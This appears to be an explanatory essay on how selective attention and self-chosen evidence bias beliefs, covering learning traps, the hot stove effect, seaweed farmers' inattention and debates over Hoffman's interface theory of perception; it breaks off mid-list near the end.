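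Maćkowiak and colleagues consider how someone with so little attention could work out the best way to use it. They answer that people behave *as if* they had worked it out, mainly in decisions they make again and again. A manager who reads hundreds of résumés a day, for example, knows where to look. The researchers think the model fits new and hurried decisions less well, such as what to look at when the car in front spins out of control.

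The agent's prior can also be wrong. In the hiring example, information isn't worth gathering once the employer is more than 88 percent sure either way. If she believes that only one in ten applicants from a certain town is good, she will reject them all without reading their applications. If half of them are good, she is badly mistaken and no longer collects the evidence that could correct her. This danger grows when people choose repeatedly and learn only from their own choices. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that wrong priors can do more harm in this model because they affect what people attend to as well as what they conclude.

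### Fishing for compliments

If knowing one's selection rule removes the bias, it should be difficult to bias oneself on purpose. Derek Parfit thought it could be done, and wrote that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Bernhard Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018), argues that this can't work for a rational person who knows she is doing it.

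Salow compares her to a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The case sounds fairly strong, but the juror already knew that the prosecutor would mention only incriminating facts. She has no reason to become more confident in the defendant's guilt if the case is about as strong as she expected, and she should become less confident if it is weaker. Similarly, someone who reads a creationist book hoping to lose her belief in evolution may find its best arguments weaker than she expected, and end up believing in evolution more firmly.

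His main example is a person who wants to believe that her colleagues like her. Suppose she asks a loyal friend who knows the truth to tell her if they do and to say nothing if they don't. The plan is useless because she would infer from the friend's silence that they don't, for the same reason that the informed critic can infer that a comment was calm.

A person can get around this by exploiting her own irrationality or bad memory. She could print the arguments she dislikes in Comic Sans and rely on being swayed by the font, or she could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular and hope that by then she has forgotten asking. Salow doesn't count either plan as open-eyed inquiry.

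A more respectable method is to choose when to stop inquiring. Salow mentions a person who wants only to be at least 90 percent confident and so keeps inquiring until she is. This improves her chances of ending up with the belief she wants, but the average-posterior result limits how often it can work. If she starts at 40 percent, she can succeed at most four times in nine. If she succeeded more often, her average final credence would exceed 40 percent, even if it fell to zero whenever she failed.

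Salow's proof depends on what he calls the access principle, that a person's evidence always settles what her evidence is. Many philosophers reject it. They think that someone who looks at a red wall in good light can learn that it is red, while someone who looks at a white wall under a red lamp learns only that it looks red, and can't tell that she has learned less. Salow replies that if they were right, a person could find out that she is popular without any risk of finding out that she isn't. She would ask a friend to paint a white wall red if people like her, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. If people like her, she would see that the wall is red and so know that they do. If they don't, she would learn nothing about whether they do. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that the access principle is true, though he admits that his conclusion is radical and that some readers will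 prefer to accept that the trick works.

Dorst's uncorrected critic resembles someone looking at this wall. After an aggressive comment, she is certain that Polder was aggressive, but after a calm one, she still thinks he may have been. She could avoid the bias by reasoning that she would have noticed aggression. Whether or not Salow is right about walls, his argument shows that she is biased only if she fails to use that fact.

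So people who plan to flatter themselves have to know the rule by which they select evidence, and knowing it defeats the plan if they reason well. Salow accepts that people often reason badly, and that a reading list like Parfit's may therefore work in practice. People who select evidence unintentionally may not know their rule.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues for a further exception. He thinks a rational person can predict which way her own opinion will move when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the average-posterior rule against him. Salow's proof doesn't settle the dispute, because he assumes that people know how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. If Dorst is right, the critic's opinion might drift even if she knows exactly what she tends to notice, because she is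 unsure how to interpret it.

### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

When people who disagree about capital punishment read the same studies, some suggesting that it deters murder and some that it doesn't, they tend to end up further apart. According to Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), they pay more attention to the studies they dislike than to the ones they like, and the flaws they find are often real.

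Kelly sees nothing wrong with rejecting an argument because of a real flaw, even if one went looking for it. He imagines two versions of Cebes, who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. One Cebes decides that the argument must be bad because its conclusion is false. The other is just as sure that the conclusion is false, but his doubt makes him examine the argument until he finds a word that changes its meaning halfway through. Only the second has a good reason to reject the argument. Kelly says the same about desire. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to refute arguments that people have no knowledge or free will. If he found a genuine mistake in one, his reason for rejecting it was as good as it would have been if he had wanted the argument to succeed.

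But someone can be right about every flaw she finds and still have a distorted view of the research. Suppose ten studies test whether the death penalty deters murder. Five found that it does, five found that it doesn't, and two on each side have a serious flaw. A supporter of the death penalty checks only the five that found it doesn't. She finds the flaws in two of them and concludes that the evidence favors her view by five studies to three.

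Her mistake is to count the studies she didn't check as if they were sound. About two of those five probably have flaws as well, so she should count the five as roughly three. Under Rubin's condition, she could ignore how she chose which studies to check, because her choice depended on their conclusions, which she had seen, and not on hidden flaws. She could go on checking only unwelcome studies without expecting her opinion to drift, as long as she allowed for flaws in the studies she hadn't checked.

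Kelly describes another habit that is harder to correct for. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor without it. Someone who believes in deterrence has an explanation ready and stops there. Someone who doesn't will look for another, and may realize that the first state is richer. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternatives a person is aware of, so the doubter now has good reason to be less impressed by the evidence than the believer is. The believer can use the studies she checked to estimate how many unchecked ones have flaws, but she has no comparable way to estimate the chance that there is a good explanation she hasn't thought of. Salow's proof doesn't help her either, since he assumes that inquiry never reveals new possibilities.

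Kelly is reluctant to condemn these habits. He says that how long to spend on an argument is a practical question, and that the answer may depend on whether one has a plane to catch. Scientists also work harder on results that don't fit their theories than on results that do, and this seems sensible.

He does criticize failing to adjust once one knows about the habit. He imagines hearing about a man called Leopold only from someone who passes on everything bad about him and nothing good. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until one finds out that the informant is doing this. Likewise, people who learn that they scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely should become less confident in their long-held opinions, because those opinions have probably benefited from the uneven scrutiny.

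### Do people know what they overlook?

All these repairs require people to know something about their own selection rules, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Dorst points out that habits of attention mostly operate below awareness. He adds that if people can't attend to everything in front of them, we shouldn't expect them to also attend to how they notice things. The critic, for example, would have to ask a further question about herself for each comment.

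Even people who know how their evidence was selected may not correct for it. Brundage, Little and You (2024) review research on "selection neglect", the tendency to treat selected evidence as if it were representative. This neglect is hard to establish outside the laboratory, where it is often unclear how someone should have corrected for selection. Some experimenters have therefore told people how the evidence was selected and given them tasks with a clearly correct way to allow for it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that these experiments strongly support the view that people neglect selection. This counts against relying on awareness alone, since a critic could admit that she tends to notice aggression and still think that 60 of Polder's hundred comments were aggressive.

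However, the critic can correct for her habit without knowing exactly how strong it is. Take the critic with the weaker habit, who checks for aggression in 90 percent of aggressive comments and half of the calm ones. If she ignores the habit, her average will be 60 percent, which is too high. If she thinks the first figure is only 70 percent, she will give each unchecked comment a 37.5 percent chance of having been aggressive, and her average will be about 56 percent, which is still too high but closer to the truth. If she thinks she never misses aggression, she will overcorrect and end up at 45 percent, which is also closer than 60.

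She could discover her habit without introspection by listening to a recording of one discussion, counting the aggressive comments, and comparing the total with her notes. She could also avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to assess only every fifth comment, whatever it sounded like, and basing her estimate on those. She would have evidence about fewer comments, but what Polder said would no longer affect which ones she assessed.

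The forager has a harder task, because she has no list of the nests she passed. But she could ask a botanist who knows birds to walk the stream bank with her. If he points out six nests and she had noticed none of them, she will know that her not noticing nests is weak evidence that there are none, even along streams he has never visited.

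## What happens when an agent learns only from what it seeks out

The botanist can point out nests because anyone who looks up can see them. Other facts are harder to learn. Suppose the forager has to eat a kind of fruit to find out whether it is good. Her desires then determine which kinds she tries, and so what evidence she gets, and one bad fruit may stop her from trying that kind again.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used the name "hot stove effect" for what happens when an agent learns only from what it seeks out. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will afterward avoid cold ones too.

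For example, a fruit might be worth +1 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0. A forager tries it once, tries it again only if the first one was good, and then estimates its value as the average of her results.

| Her results | How often | Her estimate | A Bayesian's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so she stops | 50% | −1 | −0.17 |
| Good, then good | 25% | +1 | +0.29 |
| Good, then bad | 25% | 0 | 0 |
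| Average | | −0.25 | −0.01 |

She recorded every payoff correctly, but foragers who follow this rule will estimate the fruit's value at −0.25 on average. If they had all tried it twice whatever happened, their average estimate would have been 0.

The rule lets them correct overestimates but not underestimates. A forager who overrates the fruit keeps eating it and soon finds out, while one who underrates it stops and never gets the results that would change her mind. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even if learners only try an option less often instead of giving it up. Suppose the forager tries the fruit three more times after a good start and once more after a bad one. Her estimate will average 0.25 after a good start and −0.5 after a bad one, or −0.125 overall, so the bias is half as large as before.

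These numbers are consistent with the result that a Bayesian's average posterior equals her prior, because the forager isn't a Bayesian. She treats one bad fruit as if it showed what that kind is usually like. Suppose she knew that a third of all kinds of fruit are good three times in four, a third are good half the time, and a third are good one time in four. One bad fruit would then be weak evidence, and her estimates would be those in the last column. They are nearly unbiased for this kind of fruit, and exactly unbiased on average across all kinds. Even so, twice as many Bayesians underrate this kind as overrate it, and those who underrate it don't try it again.

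Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and change. A forager who can choose between this fruit and a root that is always worth 0 will tend to end up with the root. She stopped trying the fruit after a bad experience, so she may look timid even though she doesn't dislike risk.

### Learning which beans are good

Fazio, Eiser and Shook studied this kind of learning in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), using a computer game in which 88 students had to eat beans to survive. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Some added 10 units of energy and others took 10 away, and no simple rule separated them. Players began with 100 units, lost one each turn, and learned what a bean did only if they ate it. After seeing 36 beans three times each, they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They were right about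 77 percent of the bad beans they had seen before, but only 61 percent of the good ones.

A given bean always had the same effect, so bad luck can't explain this. Players presumably confused similar beans and corrected the mistake only when it led them to eat one.

To test whether people just remember bad outcomes better, Fazio and colleagues ran the game with 208 other students and told half of them what each bean they refused would have done. In this group, the gap between good and bad beans disappeared. These players made about as many mistakes overall as those who learned only from the beans they accepted, but their mistakes no longer tended to be pessimistic.

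What players stood to gain or lose also affected what they learned. In another version, good beans earned 10 points and bad ones took away 2, or good beans earned 2 and bad ones took away 10. Players accepted 73 percent of beans in the first case and 63 percent in the second, and players who accepted more beans showed a smaller gap.

In the last experiment, 75 students first read notes, supposedly from earlier players, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes called these beans good and others called them bad, and either could be wrong. Players who had wrongly heard that the beans were good tried them, and by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as players who had received a correct warning. Those who had wrongly heard that the beans were bad mostly went on refusing them and did much worse than everyone else in the final test. Eating fewer beans only partly explains this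 result. The notes still made some difference after the researchers allowed for how often players had tried the beans, so some players probably believed what they had read.

Players also tended to call unfamiliar beans bad even when they had learned the effect of every bean they met, so the feedback loop doesn't explain all the pessimism in these experiments. But a simulation suggests that the loop is enough to produce the gap in accuracy between familiar good and bad beans. Fazio and colleagues describe an artificial neural network that learned the same 36 beans. It made no errors when it got feedback on every bean. When it got feedback only on beans it "ate", it identified nearly all the bad ones but only 70 percent of the good ones. Unlike the players, it showed no further pessimism about unfamiliar beans once the researchers accounted for this gap.

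The players learned to get more good outcomes than bad ones while coming to believe that most beans were bad, which Fazio and colleagues find ironic.

### Attention and learning traps

Selective attention can make the loop worse. Suppose a beekeeper visits hives where bees are dangerous only if they have both stripes and six legs. She collects honey from several hives of spotted bees, and then striped bees sting her. She decides that stripes mean danger and stops looking at legs. She now avoids all striped bees, including the harmless ones with two legs. The spotted bees she still visits always give her honey, so her rule seems to work perfectly.

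In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) had 101 people play a game like this. The players met 16 varieties of bee that differed in four features, two of which mattered. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and from dangerous ones cost 10. About half the participants learned about every hive, and the others only about hives they tried to harvest.

In a later test without feedback, the fully informed group chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time and the other group 71.5 percent. The other group's choices also fit a rule based on a single feature more closely than the informed group's did, so its members weren't just guessing more. On average, they thought that 36 percent of hives held dangerous bees, compared with 28 percent in the informed group and a true figure of 25 percent. The difference between the two groups' estimates could be chance.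 The groups didn't differ reliably in what they earned in the test, partly because a few informed players harvested from almost every hive and got stung.

In computer simulations by Rich and Gureckis, the trap arose only when selective attention was combined with self-chosen evidence. A standard model of how people learn categories developed a lasting bias when it learned only from the options it approached, but not when it got feedback equally often on randomly chosen options. The bias therefore came from which options the model learned about, not from how little feedback it got. Preventing the model from shifting its attention between features also removed the lasting bias, although the model then took longer to learn which options to avoid. When the model got feedback on every option, selective attention helped it.

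In *The limits of learning* (2018), Rich and Gureckis define a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience. They made several changes to the task that they expected would help people avoid the trap, but people kept falling into it.

In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) replicated the trap with 456 people and tested whether early experience contributes to it. They told all participants beforehand that combinations of features would perfectly predict whether a bee was dangerous. Some participants then saw an early sequence in which one feature misleadingly seemed to separate safe bees from dangerous ones. Others saw every kind of safe bee before any dangerous one, and the rest saw bees in random order.

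| Share using a one-feature rule in the final test | Feedback on every bee | Feedback only on bees approached |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5% | 21% |
| Misleading early sequence | 8% | 43% |
| All safe kinds first | 4% | 29% |

An unlucky start therefore doubled the share of people in the trap, but only if their later evidence depended on their choices. A helpful start didn't protect people any better than a random one. Among those who learned only from the bees they approached, people who relied mostly on a one-feature rule finished with about 98 points, while those who used the correct rule finished with 123.

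### The seaweed farmers

In the bee game, people don't see the facts they don't seek out. Outside the laboratory, people can also fail to learn from facts they encounter every day. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had been growing the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers cut pieces called pods from the last harvest, tie them to lines in shallow water, and harvest about five weeks later.

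The researchers surveyed 489 farmers. Nearly all could say how far apart their lines were and what distance was best. But 86 percent couldn't say how large their pods were, and 87 percent wouldn't guess the best size. Pods on a single plot varied a good deal, so the farmers hadn't just forgotten a uniform size they were using.

To find out whether size mattered, the researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. On 65 plots, they sorted the farmer's own pods into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. They estimated that the typical farmer could earn 7 percent more by switching from his average size to the best of the three, and 23 percent more by switching from the worst to the best. On the other 52 plots they tried a wider range of sizes, and the estimated gain over the farmer's average was 38 percent. These are projections from the trials, since the researchers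 didn't track the farmers' incomes afterward. The trials also suggested that most farmers already had the right distance between pods, which they did pay attention to.

The farmers helped with the planting and weighing and saw all the results, but in the next survey they hadn't changed their pod sizes in any detectable way. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table showing which size had earned the most on his own plot, and talked him through it. Two months later, the share who reported changing a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to a control group, and measured pod size had risen by about 7 grams on the same comparison, from an original average of 106 grams.

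The 7 grams is weak evidence by itself, because one version of the analysis couldn't rule out chance. The difference between the farmers' responses to the trial and to the table was clearer. But the farmers knew the researchers would give them the results later, so they had less reason to work out the answer themselves. The table also came with a recommendation, and some farmers may have followed it without seeing the relationship. Hanna and colleagues doubt this, because only about a tenth of the farmers had said they would change their methods on the advice of an aid organization or the government.

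Most of these farmers had no opinion about the best pod size, so they held no false belief about it. But they planted as if size made no difference, much as the forager who steps without looking acts as if there were no snakes.

### How neglecting one thing leads to error about another

Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' behavior with a model by Joshua Schwartzstein, in which people decide what to notice based on what they already believe. Suppose a farmer thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that pod size matters, and that tracking it would earn him $5,000 over the years if it does. The expected benefit of tracking is then $50. If he values the effort it takes at $60, he reasonably doesn't bother. But if size does matter, he gives up $5,000 to save $60 worth of effort, and he never notices the evidence that would show him his mistake.

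In the model of rational inattention, by contrast, people know what is worth attending to, so they lose no more by ignoring something than they save in effort. In Schwartzstein's model, people have to learn what deserves attention from what they have already attended to, so past experience can mislead them and their losses have no such limit. Hanna and colleagues repeat a story about farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. In cold weather the farmers put blankets over the hoods, as one might for an animal, but they didn't change the oil filters.

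The neglect can also produce false beliefs about things a person does notice. Suppose figs ripen better in sunlight, so that 70 percent of sunny trees and 20 percent of shaded ones have ripe fruit. The side of the stream itself makes no difference, but 80 percent of the trees on the east bank are in the sun, compared with 20 percent on the west bank. The forager keeps track of which bank a tree is on, but not whether it is in the sun. She will find ripe fruit on 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20, or 60 percent, of the eastern trees, and on 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20, or 30 percent, of the western ones.

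Both percentages are correct, and they will help her find food as long as the light stays the same. But if she concludes that the east bank itself is good for figs, she is wrong, and she will expect a shaded eastern tree to have a 60 percent chance of ripe fruit when its chance is 20 percent. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Visiting more trees won't remove it, but will make her more confident that the banks explain where the fruit is, so she will have less reason to start noticing the light.

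The seaweed farmers seem to have avoided this second kind of error. They cut their pods without regard to size, so pod size didn't vary regularly with spacing, and their views about spacing turned out to be about right. Neglecting one feature distorts a person's view of another only if the two tend to be correlated.

### What exploration costs

Zachary Irving argues that good attention has to balance exploration with exploitation, which means using what one already knows to be rewarding. He uses this to challenge Siegel's view that attention can inherit irrationality from the outlook behind it. Mind-wandering and childlike or creative thinking are ways of exploring that don't rest on inferences, so Siegel's account provides no way to judge whether someone does them too much or too little. Irving concludes that either her account is incomplete or cognitive scientists are wrong that attention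 should strike this balance.

The example of the trapped beekeeper supports his view well. Her problem is that she explores too little. Although she generalized from a few stings, her rule fits everything that has happened to her since, and it isn't obvious that the rule makes her attention irrational.

A defender of Siegel could answer that "too little" here means too little for collecting honey, which makes the standard practical. This is partly right. A beekeeper who cared only about the truth would open every hive and accept the stings, so accuracy alone can't determine where she should stop. The right balance between learning more and avoiding stings depends on what she wants and how long she has to use what she learns.

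Suppose the forager's usual grove gives her 5 figs a day. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a distant grove would give her 10 a day and a 70 percent chance that it has none. A day there would yield 3 figs on average, 2 fewer than her usual grove. If the distant grove is good, she gains 5 extra figs on every later day, so her expected gain is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 figs per later day. On average, the trip leaves her with more figs if she will forage for at least two more days afterward.

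If she is so hungry that a day without food would kill her, she should stay where she is. Her hunger keeps her ignorant of the distant grove, but she isn't wrong about it as long as she still gives it a 30 percent chance. She would be wrong to conclude from never going there that it wasn't worth the trip. People may be prone to this mistake. Rich and Gureckis cite experiments suggesting that people who get no feedback may store the outcome they expected as if it had happened. A forager who did this would grow more confident that the grove was barren each time she decided not to go.

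Exploration is easier when mistakes do little harm. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and understood the task's true structure better. Outside the laboratory, children can presumably explore with less risk because adults feed and protect them.

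Exploring also takes mental effort, which people seem to limit. According to *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants usually sampled options they were unsure about, but preferred better-known ones when their overall uncertainty was highest. Avoiding uncertainty at those times let them decide faster, and they learned just as well despite observing less.

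Watching other people try things spares an agent the risk of trying them itself, but it often isn't enough to get the agent out of a learning trap. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) ran five experiments in which people who had fallen into a trap watched a partner follow the best rule. Some escaped, but most didn't, mainly because they had trouble working out the rule from the partner's choices. The forager could have the same difficulty with the botanist. If she sees him walk past a shaded tree on the east bank and pick ripe figs from a sunny one on the west, she learns about those two trees but may not realize that he chose between them by how much sun they get.

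## Whether useful representations must be true ones

Even a forager who tried every tree would depend on senses that evolved to keep her ancestors alive. Her needs may therefore affect how her senses encode facts as well as which facts she takes in, and the encoding may not have to be true to be useful.

### Warm hands and cold hands

In *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states* (1996), the philosopher Kathleen Akins challenged the idea that the senses describe objective features of the world. She argued that they often work "narcissistically", meaning that their signals depend on the animal's own interests.

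Her example is the sense of temperature. If someone holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in tepid water, the tepid water feels colder to the hand that was in warm water. Some patches of skin also have more temperature receptors than others, so the same object can feel different on different parts of the body. And a receptor fires fastest at one temperature and more slowly above and below it, so two temperatures can produce the same firing rate. Such receptors would make a bad thermometer, but an animal may have more use for a warning that its skin is losing heat than for an exact reading.

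When a person puts a warm left hand and a cold right hand in the same bowl of tepid water, whether the hands' signals are true depends on what they mean. If the left hand's signal means that the water is at 15 degrees and the right hand's means that it is at 30, at least one signal is false. If the signals mean that the water is cooling the left hand and warming the right, both are true, because tepid water cools a warm hand and warms a cold one. The person would then be mistaken only if she concluded that the left side of the bowl was colder.

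A representation has to be capable of being wrong, and on the second reading this one still is. Menthol makes skin feel cool when it isn't losing any extra heat, and the signal is then false even as a report about the skin. So the second reading doesn't just pick a relation that the sense always gets right, which someone could do to defend any sense.

### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a far more radical conclusion from the usefulness of perception. His "interface theory" compares what people perceive to the icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon lets someone open a file, but there is no blue rectangle inside the computer. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and his colleague Chetan Prakash write that something in the world makes people see a lion, but that it almost surely doesn't resemble one. *Interfacing consciousness*, a later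 statement of the theory, says the probability that an apple someone sees is really there is "almost certainly zero", however she observes it.

One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles. He infers that the beetle relies on a rule of thumb that used to work, rather than on true information about females. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen has replied that the beetle may be correctly representing a shiny brown surface. If so, its mistake lies in how it responds to what it sees.

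Much of the argument for the interface theory concerns things that harm an organism when it has too little or too much of them. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives oxygen and blood sugar as examples. The payoff function, which assigns each state of the world a value for the organism's survival and reproduction, then rises and falls as the amount increases.

Suppose a frog lays its eggs in pools with six levels of saltiness, and the eggs do best at the middle levels. The frog can see only two colors.

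| Saltiness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs that hatch | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| What an "ordered" frog sees | pale | pale | pale | dark | dark | dark |
| What a "tuned" frog sees | pale | pale | dark | dark | pale | pale |

Each frog chooses between two pools, and each pool is equally likely to have any of the six levels. The ordered frog's colors don't help it, because pale and dark pools both average 4.67 hatchlings. Seeing levels 1 and 2 as pale and the rest as dark would raise its average to only 5.56. The tuned frog chooses a dark pool whenever it can and averages 6.44.

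The tuned frog sees the freshest and the saltiest water as the same pale color. Hoffman's group calls a perception veridical, or truthful, only if it preserves the structure of the world, which here is the order from fresh to salty. The frog's perception isn't veridical by that definition, but that doesn't make it false, just as shelving books by subject doesn't misstate their heights. It would be false if pale meant "fresher than dark", since some pale pools are saltier than dark ones, but nothing in the frog's behavior gives pale that meaning. Pale could just as well mean "saltiness 1, 2, 5 or 6" or "bad for eggs", and both are true of every pale pool.

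The tuned frog's perception is therefore partial, because it leaves out whether a bad pool is too fresh or too salty. The tuned frog beats the ordered one only because both are limited to two colors. A frog with three colors, one for levels 1 and 2, one for 3 and 4, and one for 5 and 6, would preserve the order and match the tuned frog's average of 6.44.

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally by checking all 15 ways to group four equally likely states. One grouping carries one bit of information and lets a perceiver answer a certain question perfectly. Another carries 1.5 bits but allows a correct answer only 75 percent of the time, because it merges two states that have different answers. But if a perceiver keeps all its distinctions and can add more without penalty, the best payoff it can get never falls.

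### What "fitness beats truth" proves

Hoffman's group also has a theorem, which Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, prove for two competing strategies. Both strategies have the same sensory states, the same payoff function and the same prior probabilities for states of the world. They differ in how they choose:

- "Truth" works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensory state and looks up the payoff of that state. It chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
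- "Fitness-only" considers every state that could lie behind each sensory state. It averages their payoffs, weighted by probability, and chooses the option with the highest average.

In their example, an animal has to choose between two foods that it can tell apart only by a sensory signal. If the signals are smells, the numbers are these:

| | Payoff | Probability given smell A | Probability given smell B |
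|---|---|---|---|
| Rich food | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| Plain food | 4 | 69% | 20% |
| Poor food | 3 | 23% | 60% |
| Average payoff | | 5 | 6.6 |

Smell A most likely comes from the plain food and smell B from the poor food, so Truth chooses A and averages 5. Fitness-only chooses B and averages 6.6.

In the theorem, animals using the two strategies compete for territories. A strategy eventually takes over a very large population if it does at least as well as its rival against both kinds of opponent, and better against at least one. Fitness-only can fail to take over only when both strategies prefer the same territory. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues put the chance of that at no more than 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensory states, so the probability that Fitness-only wins is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) across all possible payoff functions and priors. This minimum is one in three for an animal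 with 4 sensory states, and 98 percent for one with 101.

But Fitness-only also depends on the truth, because it uses the probability of each food given each smell. Those probabilities are all the information Truth has, and Fitness-only uses them better, because Truth ignores the 20 percent chance that smell B comes from the rich food. So the theorem shows that acting on a best guess as if it were certain is a bad idea. Someone who cared only about accuracy could agree, because a well-calibrated report would give smell B a 20 percent chance of coming from the rich food.

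An animal might instead store only the two averages, 5 and 6.6, and have no idea which foods there are. It would know much less about the world, but what it represented would still be right. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues say they put both strategies in one framework so that the strategies could compete, and that they think it is misguided anyway to treat perception as inference to states of the world. That may be so, but then the contest they analyze isn't between true and false perceptions.

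*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* uses a different mathematical argument, which counts how many of all possible payoff functions preserve a given structure. For example, there are 10 billion ways to assign one of ten payoffs to each of ten amounts of a resource. Only 92,378 of them give a payoff that never falls as the amount rises. As the numbers of amounts and payoffs grow, the share that preserves order approaches zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that natural selection almost surely doesn't produce accurate perception of order.

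This count gives equal weight to every assignment, including those in which the payoff jumps at random from one amount to the next. Cailin O'Connor has objected that assuming so little connection between the structure of the world and that of payoffs is unwarranted. Her objection doesn't rule out cases like the frog's, where payoffs change smoothly but still rise and fall. In those cases, though, the tuned perception was only partial.

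### Are payoffs part of the world?

If the frog's colors mean "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs", the frog sees something true about the pools. Hoffman rejects this interpretation. In Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he says that perceptual experiences are good-enough ways to get more fitness points than one's competitors. He doesn't think they represent either payoffs or objective features of the world accurately. He adds that payoffs depend on the organism. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* illustrates this with eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala but would kill a hungry person.

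The payoff from eating the leaves depends on who eats them, but it is still a fact about koalas, people and leaves, and a botanist with no interest in eating the leaves could confirm it. A koala would be wrong to take the leaves to be good for everyone, but that would be a further assumption, like the one about the two sides of the bowl. Hoffman's point about good-enough solutions is better, because a rule that usually picks out good pools will sometimes pick out bad ones. But these ordinary errors wouldn't show that the frog is wrong about every pool.

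The psychologist Shimon Edelman accepts that perception serves as an interface. In *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots* (2014), he argues that perception can still be truthful about relations, even if not about objects, and that evolution should favor this kind of truth.

### Does the argument defeat itself?

The theory's more radical claims face another problem. Hoffman supports them with evolutionary theory, which is about organisms, genes and resources. If these are only icons, it is unclear why we should trust a theory about them. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that this makes Hoffman's theory self-defeating, and that Hoffman can't avoid this problem by appealing to Universal Darwinism, the idea that variation, inheritance and selection work the same way no matter what varies.

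In their reply, *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories*, Hoffman's group stand by the claim that the probability of evolution producing true perception of the world's structure is zero. The biology journal version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) suggests one defense, since it states the theorem conditionally. If perception involves inferring states of the objective world, a strategy that doesn't try to estimate those states does better. Someone making this kind of argument can assume what their opponents believe about evolution without endorsing it.

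This defense works against someone who thinks that evolution guarantees true perception, but it doesn't establish that there are no lions. If the borrowed beliefs conflict, at least one of them is wrong, but it could be the assumption about which perceptions evolution favors. A purely abstract Darwinism doesn't help much either. To apply it to human eyes, Hoffman would need to know a good deal about the world, namely that people inherit their senses, compete, and face payoffs of the right shape.

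A related complaint, from a critic named Hummel, is that if the theory were true, nobody could know it. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash answer that data can never prove any scientific theory true, and that theirs makes testable predictions. But Hummel can accept that science never offers proof and still worry that this theory, unlike most, undermines the evidence for it.

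### One set of senses for many goals

The tuned frog did well because it had only one task. Suppose it also eats fly larvae, and that pools with saltiness 1 to 6 contain 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 of them. The pools that look pale to it average 5 larvae, and so do the ones that look dark, so its colors don't help it find food. The frog with three colors can lay its eggs in pools of middling saltiness and feed in the freshest ones.

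Even an animal with a single goal may need to perceive more than the tuned frog does. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* summarizes an objection by the psychologist Barton Anderson, who thinks interface theory neglects how animals adjust their behavior during their lives. An animal that perceives only that something is wrong can't tell which way to correct it. The tuned frog knows that a pale pool is bad, but not whether to look for fresher or saltier water.

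In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez rebuilt one of Hoffman's models to test the effect of a second source of information. The model's agent detects a quantity between 0 and 1 and turns it into one of four signals, which it uses to choose among resources. Hoffman is right when a middling quantity is best, since an interface strategy then earns 0.67 and the best order-preserving strategy earns 0.48.

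Martínez then adapts the model to bark beetles, which choose a host tree by its smell and the color of its bark. In his version, a weak smell is best on dark trees and a strong one on light trees. A beetle whose signals suit only light trees earns about 0.40, and one whose signals mark both weak and strong smells as good earns 0.44. A beetle whose signals preserve the order of the smells from weak to strong earns 0.66, because it can choose the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. Interface strategies win again only if the best smells for the two kinds of tree are close together. Some of the gap seems to come from flexible behavior, since only the third beetle adjusts its response to the color of the bark. But that flexibility would be of little use if its signals did not distinguish weak smells from strong ones.

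Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, let such strategies evolve. Each simulation went like this:

1. It began with 1,000 agents that each saw 11 amounts of a resource in two colors, red and green, assigned at random.
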